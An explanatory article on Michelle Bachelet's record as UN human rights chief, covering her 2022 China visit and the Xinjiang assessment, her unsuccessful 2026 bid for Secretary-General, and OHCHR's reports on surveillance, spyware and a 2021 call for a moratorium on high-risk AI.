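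At the end of her visit she made a statement, reprinted as *UN rights chief Michelle Bachelet speaks about her official visit to China*. She praised China's "tremendous achievements" in reducing poverty and welcomed several legal reforms. On Xinjiang, she said she had raised the lack of independent judges overseeing the centres, allegations of ill-treatment there, and the police's use of 15 "indicators" to identify supposed extremists. She could not assess the full scale of the programme, and she relayed the government's assurance that it had dismantled the centres. She was more direct about Hong Kong, calling the arrests of lawyers, activists and journalists there "deeply worrying".

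Bachelet's visit to China disappointed Uyghur advocates, and rights campaigners called it a propaganda win for Beijing, as Dou (2022) reported in *U.N. human rights chief disappoints Uyghur advocates on visit to China*. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, said it was time for OHCHR to publicly acknowledge the scale and gravity of the violations, according to Amnesty's *UN must do more to address crimes against humanity in Xinjiang*. Human Rights Watch wrote that Bachelet had "turned her back on victims". Germany had long worked to bring about the visit, but the German Federal Foreign Office (2022) said it had failed to achieve what Berlin had hoped. In June, more than 200 groups, many of them Uyghur, Tibetan or from Hong Kong, called on her to resign.

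Bachelet defended the visit by saying it "was not an investigation". She said official trips are too conspicuous for detailed and discreet inquiry, but this one let her raise concerns directly with China's leaders. She had also obtained an annual senior meeting and a working group on subjects that included minority rights and counter-terrorism, which mattered because OHCHR had no staff in China. East Asia Forum (2022), an Australian policy journal, pointed out that nobody had said whether the talks would be private, have a timetable or benchmarks, or include independent groups.

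Bachelet was right that she could not have investigated Xinjiang with Chinese officials at her side, but she had not investigated Venezuela during her three days in Caracas either. Her staff had done that beforehand, and she published their findings two weeks after she left. Her assessment of Xinjiang was also nearly ready, but she did not publish it for another three months, even though Human Rights Watch urged her to in *UN Rights Chief Urged to Release Xinjiang Report and Correct Course* (2022). The Council had requested the Venezuela report and set a date for it, but OHCHR was assessing Xinjiang under its general mandate, without such a request, so she could decide when to publish.

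Some of the delay was useful, because the office gave China the text for comment, as it does with any government, and had new evidence to examine, including police files from Xinjiang that leaked during her visit. There was also a campaign to stop publication. In late August she spoke of "tremendous pressure to publish or not to publish" and said that about 40 states had signed a letter asking her not to.

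### The Xinjiang assessment

OHCHR published its Xinjiang assessment on 31 August 2022, in what The Daily Beast called the final minutes of Bachelet's term. OHCHR (2022) relied mostly on documents: Chinese laws, court decisions and official statistics, satellite images, and leaked files that it used only where other sources agreed with them. It also drew on 40 in-depth interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016.

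It found that China had arbitrarily detained members of these minorities on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, under anti-terrorism laws so vague that officials could apply them to almost anyone. It judged allegations of patterns of torture and of individual cases of sexual violence credible, but OHCHR could not establish the exact extent of the abuse. It also found serious signs of coercive birth control and some indications of forced labour. Its central legal finding was that the detentions, together with the wider loss of rights, "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

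Crimes against humanity are acts such as imprisonment or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The UN human rights office wrote "may" because only a court can convict, and China does not belong to the International Criminal Court. Unlike the US government, the office did not accuse China of genocide. But its assessment was much stronger than anything Bachelet had said in China, and it carried the UN's authority. Amnesty International condemned the "inexcusable delay" but said this should not distract from the report's significance. Uyghur groups hailed the report as a turning point, according to *China's treatment of Uyghurs may be crime against humanity*, in the Turkistan Times.

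China rejected the assessment as a smear and sent a long rebuttal, which OHCHR published alongside the assessment. Nine days later, China's ambassador in Geneva said the country could no longer cooperate with the office. The working group, the main practical gain from the visit, had depended on OHCHR not publishing its findings. Contact later resumed, and an OHCHR team went to Beijing in June 2024, but that August the office said many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

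On 6 October 2022 the United States, Britain, Canada and others asked the Human Rights Council only to hold a debate on the assessment. According to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022), the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, and it was only the second time in its 16 years that it had voted down a motion. Beijing had lobbied hard. The Muslim-majority countries Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Mauritania voted with China, according to GMA Network's *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate*. Dolkun Isa, president of the World Uyghur Congress, called the result "a disaster" in The Business Standard's *UN body rejects debate on China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims*.

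Nineteen votes had been enough to set up the Venezuela mission because only seven states opposed it. Far more states supported China, and Bachelet could not change that. But by publishing the assessment on her last day, she left it without its most prominent advocate. Her successor, Volker Türk, did not start until 17 October, so the office had only an acting head during the vote. One can't know whether a High Commissioner in post would have won over two or three of the states that abstained, but that could have changed the result.

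### Leaving after one term

Bachelet had announced on 13 June 2022, about two weeks after returning from China, that she would not seek a second term. She said she wanted to go back to Chile and her family, and had made the decision before the trip. Many people doubted her explanation because campaigners were demanding her resignation at the time and China was trying to suppress the assessment. Western governments were also unhappy with her, and she might have struggled to get reappointed.

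Her explanation is still plausible. She was 70, and her predecessor had also left after one term. No document or witness has shown that anyone pushed her out. The doubts are based only on the timing, and if she had decided before May, criticism of the visit cannot have been the reason.

### The bid for Secretary-General

On 2 February 2026 Chile, Brazil and Mexico nominated Bachelet to succeed António Guterres, whose second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December. Her candidacy seemed well timed, because by informal custom it was Latin America's turn and no woman had ever held the post. But Gabriel Boric's government in Chile had only weeks left in office, and on 24 March, 13 days after José Antonio Kast became president, Chile withdrew its support. She could continue because Brazil and Mexico still backed her and, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next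 Secretary-General*, any member state may nominate a candidate.

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council. A recommendation needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Before voting formally, the Council holds straw polls, in which each member secretly marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A "discourage" from an elected member means one fewer vote for the candidate, but one from a permanent member signals a possible veto, which could end the candidacy regardless of other members' support.

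| Straw poll | Encourage | Discourage | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2026 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 18 September 2026 | 1 | 11 | 3 |

In August Bachelet had few supporters, but almost half the Council had not taken a position. By September most of those members had turned against her. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, got nine "encourage" votes in the September poll, according to allAfrica's *Michelle Bachelet Withdraws From Race to Become Next UN Chief* (2026). Bachelet withdrew the next day. In a video quoted in New Vision's *Chile's Bachelet quits race to be next UN chief* (2026), she said she did not regret running, though some might think "the time was not right" for a candidacy like hers.

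With 11 members against her, she could not have reached nine votes even without a veto. At least one of the 11 must have been a permanent member, since the Council has only ten elected members. The six votes against her in August could all have come from elected members, so that result doesn't show whether a permanent member opposed her.

Why they opposed her is less certain. Both news reports say that her campaign lost momentum when Chile dropped her. That is likely, since it is awkward to back a candidate whose own government won't, but no Council member is on record giving it as a reason. China may have punished her for the Xinjiang assessment, or the Trump administration may have objected to a Socialist who had legalised some abortions, but both explanations are conjecture because the Council does not disclose how each member votes. Being a Latin American woman did not set her apart either,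 since Grynspan and two Ecuadorian women were also running.

The contest continued after she withdrew. As of 4 December, the Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In the tenth, on 30 November, the permanent members used red ballots to distinguish their votes. Grynspan led with 11 "encourage" votes and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered the race late, had eight "encourage" votes and five against, one of them from a permanent member.

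## Technology and artificial intelligence at the UN human rights office

Two days before the Security Council's second straw poll, a Chilean magazine published a letter in which Alexander Heffner called Bachelet the best candidate to prevent the dangers of AI. Heffner, an American public television host, had filmed a programme with her. Most of her record on technology dates from her four years in Geneva, but Heffner also credited her work as president.

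### Chile's digital policy

Chile enacted its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all lawful traffic alike, in August 2010, five months after Bachelet handed over the presidency to Piñera. A group of deputies had introduced the bill in 2007, so it made progress during her first term, but she neither proposed nor signed it. Heffner nevertheless writes in The Clinic's *Michelle Bachelet, la mejor candidata para prevenir los peligros de la IA* (2026) that she led Chile to become the first country to guarantee net neutrality.

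Heffner also credits her Digital Agenda 2020 with a comprehensive policy on data protection and cybersecurity. Her government launched the agenda in 2015 with about 60 measures on internet access, online public services, digital business and skills. Chile's first national cybersecurity policy followed in 2017. In March 2017 she also sent Congress a data protection bill that would have created an agency to enforce privacy rules, which the existing 1999 law lacked, but the bill was still in the Senate when she left office a year later. Congress passed a much-amended version in August 2024, under Boric, to take effect on 1 December 2026.

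Her interior ministry was less careful about privacy. In 2017 it drew up a decree that would have made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for at least two years. The Comptroller General, who checks whether decrees are legal, blocked it that November. In 2021, her UN office wrote that blanket retention of such data fails the proportionality test.

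### From Silicon Valley to street protests

OHCHR had been reporting on digital privacy since 2014, when it examined government mass surveillance, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. When Bachelet took over, Access Now, a digital rights group, urged her to continue the work on surveillance and encryption. In November 2018, her third month in office, she gave a speech in Geneva on "the digital landscape of rights".

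In April 2019 Bachelet went to Silicon Valley and met executives from Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. Many technology companies were then writing their own codes of ethics. She argued that ethics differ between countries and cultures and are easy to misuse or ignore, whereas governments worldwide have already endorsed human rights. She opposed leaving companies to regulate themselves and called for a "smart mix" of measures, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019). That June, at the RightsCon conference in Tunis, she spoke about the surveillance of human rights defenders, according to Digital Watch's *RightsCon 2019 discourses the impact of technology on society and human rights* (2019). In October she gave the main speech at a New York event on whether human rights law could make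 a difference to technology. The other speakers included Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook.

In Silicon Valley she had also announced a project to help companies put human rights principles into practice, which OHCHR started in 2019 as B-Tech. It advises technology companies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking for, preventing and reporting harm to people's rights before and while a product is in use. For example, a company selling facial recognition to a police force should find out what the police want it for and whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. If the company can't reduce a serious risk, it should not make the sale.

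B-Tech gave OHCHR regular contact with companies that it had no power to inspect or fine. The companies take part voluntarily, though, and the project has mostly produced guidance. There is little public evidence that companies have changed or withdrawn products because of it.

OHCHR was firmer with governments. In June 2020, during worldwide protests against racism, it published a report on technology and peaceful assembly. Bachelet called for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests, UN News reported in *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*. Police had long filmed demonstrations, but software could now automatically identify large numbers of people in the footage, and OHCHR feared this would deter people from protesting. It told states never to use the technology to identify peaceful protesters. It also objected to internet shutdowns and to devices that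 imitate phone masts to collect the identity numbers of every phone nearby.

### Pegasus and encryption

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected. The list included the numbers of journalists, activists and politicians.

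On 14 September Bachelet told a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, that the revelations had surprised few people. *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (UN News, 2021) reports that she called the level of surveillance around the world "unprecedented" and incompatible with human rights, and that NSO's spyware affected thousands of people in 45 countries. The number of phones infected is less certain, because a phone number's presence on the list did not prove a hack and NSO denied that it was a list of targets. Her office had backed a halt to exports of surveillance technology in its 2020 report, a year before the scandal.

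OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022) returned to spyware and also covered encryption and the monitoring of public places. The office said governments should hack personal devices only as a last resort, and asked them to suspend the sale and use of hacking tools until they had adequate safeguards. It also defended encryption, which scrambles messages so only the sender and the recipient can read them. Some governments wanted phones to scan messages for illegal material before encrypting them. OHCHR objected that this would amount to searching everyone's private messages, including those of people who were not suspected of anything. The office released the report in mid-September, about two weeks after Bachelet left.

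### The 2021 report on artificial intelligence

Bachelet made her best-known intervention on technology on 15 September 2021, the day after her speech on Pegasus. She called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, and OHCHR published the report behind the call. According to Cocito and De Hert, in *United Nations*, the Human Rights Council had requested the report in a resolution of 26 September 2019. The Council asked how AI might affect privacy without proper safeguards, and wanted an answer by its session of September 2020. The report was a year late, and its recommendations were OHCHR's own.

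OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) deals with four areas:

- **Policing, security and borders.** Police use software to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. If officers have patrolled a minority neighbourhood more heavily in the past, its arrest records will make it look more dangerous and attract still more patrols. OHCHR also criticised systems that claim to read emotions from faces, because the science behind them is weak.
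- **Public services.** A Dutch court stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud that combined data on jobs, housing, benefits and health insurance. The authorities had aimed it at poor and minority neighbourhoods.
- **Employment.** Hiring software that learns from a company's past choices can repeat them. If the company used to favour white, middle-aged men, equally good candidates who are not will score lower.
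- **Information online.** Social media companies build profiles of their users and choose what to show them. Some platforms have suggested abusers as "friends" to their victims.

The Dutch case is the strongest of these because a court examined the system and ruled against it. OHCHR mostly relied on published research and on submissions from governments and campaigners. It did not investigate any systems itself or estimate how often the harms occur. The press release, which Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021) reprints, mentions people arrested because of flawed facial recognition, but the report describes no such arrest. Such arrests had occurred, including that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft in January 2020.

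The report recommends three different restrictions, which news coverage tended to run together.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law, such as governments giving citizens social scores | No end |
| Moratorium on sale and use | AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights | Once adequate safeguards exist |
| Moratorium on use | Remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Once authorities can show that it meets privacy standards, has no significant accuracy problems and does not discriminate, and five further safeguards are in place |

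Remote biometric recognition identifies people at a distance from bodily features such as the face or the way they walk. The five further safeguards come from the 2020 report on protests: human rights due diligence by the authorities, independent oversight, strict privacy laws, openness about what the authorities buy and use, and due diligence by the companies that supply the technology.

The first sentence of the UN News story left out "high risk", which made it seem that Bachelet wanted to suspend AI in general. *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021), an ABC News story, used "ban" in its headline for what was a moratorium. OHCHR was itself inconsistent about when the general moratorium should end. In its recommendations, the moratorium would end once there are "adequate safeguards", but in an earlier passage it would last until the use of the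 technology "cannot violate human rights". No one can promise that of any police tool, so the second condition would in effect create a permanent ban.

### Facial recognition in a city square

To see how OHCHR's legal tests work, suppose police want to put facial recognition cameras in a square that 20,000 people cross every day. The software turns each face into a set of measurements, compares it with the sets for people on a watchlist, and alerts an officer when two sets are similar enough.

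Legality requires a law that states in detail when police may scan a crowd. A general duty to keep order is not enough. The law should settle, for instance, whom police may put on the watchlist, who must approve the operation and how long police may keep the images.

Finding a man wanted for a stabbing is a legitimate aim. But if officers carrying his photograph would be just as likely to find him, the principle of necessity requires the police to use that method, because it intrudes less on everyone else.

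**Proportionality** requires that the benefit justify scanning 20,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. It might if the man is armed and the cameras run for one afternoon, but leaving them on all year to catch shoplifters would be much harder to justify. The police also have to count the surveillance already in the square, since several systems together may be excessive even if each one seems reasonable. OHCHR says the police may not use the cameras to identify protesters if there is a peaceful demonstration that day.

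**Non-discrimination.** An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the software checks 20,000 people a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, which makes 20 false alerts. If 16,000 of those people belong to the majority and the software wrongly flags 0.5 per 1,000 of them, they get 8 of the false alerts. The other 4,000 belong to a minority and get the remaining 12, a rate of 3 per 1,000. The minority then makes up a fifth of the crowd but gets 60% of the false alerts.

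The best systems are now much more accurate than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts. At that rate, the square would have a false alert about every two weeks. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black, which is worrying, although ten cases are too few to measure the bias reliably. Better software resolves much of the objection about accuracy, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the people it scans correctly.

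An operation has to pass all four tests. The search for the armed man might pass, but a city following OHCHR's advice would still have to wait until the conditions for lifting the moratorium were met. OHCHR evidently did not trust the police to apply the tests case by case before there were laws and independent bodies to check them.

### Objections to the call

Bachelet could not make any government follow her recommendations. The Human Rights Council's next resolution on digital privacy welcomed OHCHR's work but only noted its reports "with interest", a polite diplomatic phrase that commits nobody to a moratorium. Still, the right to privacy is binding on the great majority of states, which have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. OHCHR took its tests from that treaty and from how UN bodies and courts have interpreted it. Judges can enforce similar rules, as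 the Dutch case showed.

A more serious weakness is that OHCHR never defined "high risk". It named priority sectors, including policing, employment, health care, education and finance, but these cover a large part of the economy. A company selling software that sorts job applications could not have told from the report whether it had to stop selling it. In a report addressed to every country, OHCHR could reasonably leave the details of general principles to legislators, but a moratorium on sales needs a clear boundary. The moratorium on biometric recognition was much clearer because it named a technology and a place.

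A moratorium can also do harm, which OHCHR did not try to estimate. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists working with AI found around 20% more breast cancers than those working without it. A broad halt to AI in health care could have delayed tools like this. OHCHR cited a review of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use. Pausing those would not have harmed patients. Together, the two examples are a good reason to test medical AI before hospitals rely on it, but not to stop all of it at once.

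### What governments have adopted since

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first pass a law allowing this. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

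A judge could therefore let the police search the square for the man wanted for the stabbing, but not for a pickpocket. The EU's rule is narrower than the moratorium Bachelet wanted, because it applies only to the police and only to live identification. Police can still run recorded footage through the software under looser conditions, and the Act does not cover national security. But the prohibition has no end date. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, as OHCHR had recommended, but it lets companies sell most high-risk systems that meet a list of requirements.

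Two international texts are closer to her general approach. In March 2024, a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature that September, requires the countries that join it to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves them free to decide that none do.

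These rules should not be credited to Bachelet. The European Commission proposed its restrictions on live facial recognition in April 2021, five months before her call, and OHCHR cited the proposal with approval. Her successor, Volker Türk, later lobbied the EU's negotiators, and the 2024 texts contain ideas similar to hers, but many governments and campaign groups were promoting the same ideas. Türk has said that protections have not kept pace with digital technology, according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*.

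### Her statements on AI in 2026

Bachelet wrote much more optimistically about AI when she ran for Secretary-General. Her *Vision Statement* discusses it under sustainable development rather than human rights. It says that AI and other new technologies offer "unprecedented opportunities" to improve education, health and climate resilience, and that the UN can be a forum for ensuring that innovation serves everyone and respects human rights. It also mentions cyberattacks and disinformation as threats, and says that technology is advancing faster than states can cope with. But it proposes no ban or moratorium, and does not mention facial recognition or spyware.

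She said little more about AI on 21 April, when she answered questions from governments and civil society groups for three hours. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue for the position of the next Secretary-General*, she named AI in only one answer. Mauritania had asked about climate change and hunger in the Sahel, and she said that AI could help farmers by improving weather forecasts. Andorra asked how she would use AI in the UN's language services, and she replied only that appropriate technology could help. Peru asked what she would do about several threats to peace, including organised crime and the governance of AI, and she discussed prevention and organised crime but not AI.

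She had only two minutes for each answer, and Peru had asked her several questions at once, so that omission is weak evidence of her views. The vision statement is better evidence, because she could choose what went into it. She had also called AI a "force for good" in 2021, but as High Commissioner she followed this with a list of restrictions. A candidate for Secretary-General needs the support of governments that build and buy surveillance technology, which may be why she left the restrictions out. Leaving them out does not prove that she had changed her mind. According to Heffner's letter that September, she told him that developers should ask how AI might affect human rights before they build it, and that Silicon Valley was not doing so.

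Heffner wanted a Secretary-General who would stop superintelligent machines from taking control or wiping out humanity. The 2021 report is about what governments and companies do to people with AI, and it does not discuss the danger from superintelligence. Bachelet offered no plan for controlling superintelligence in her vision statement or in the April dialogue.
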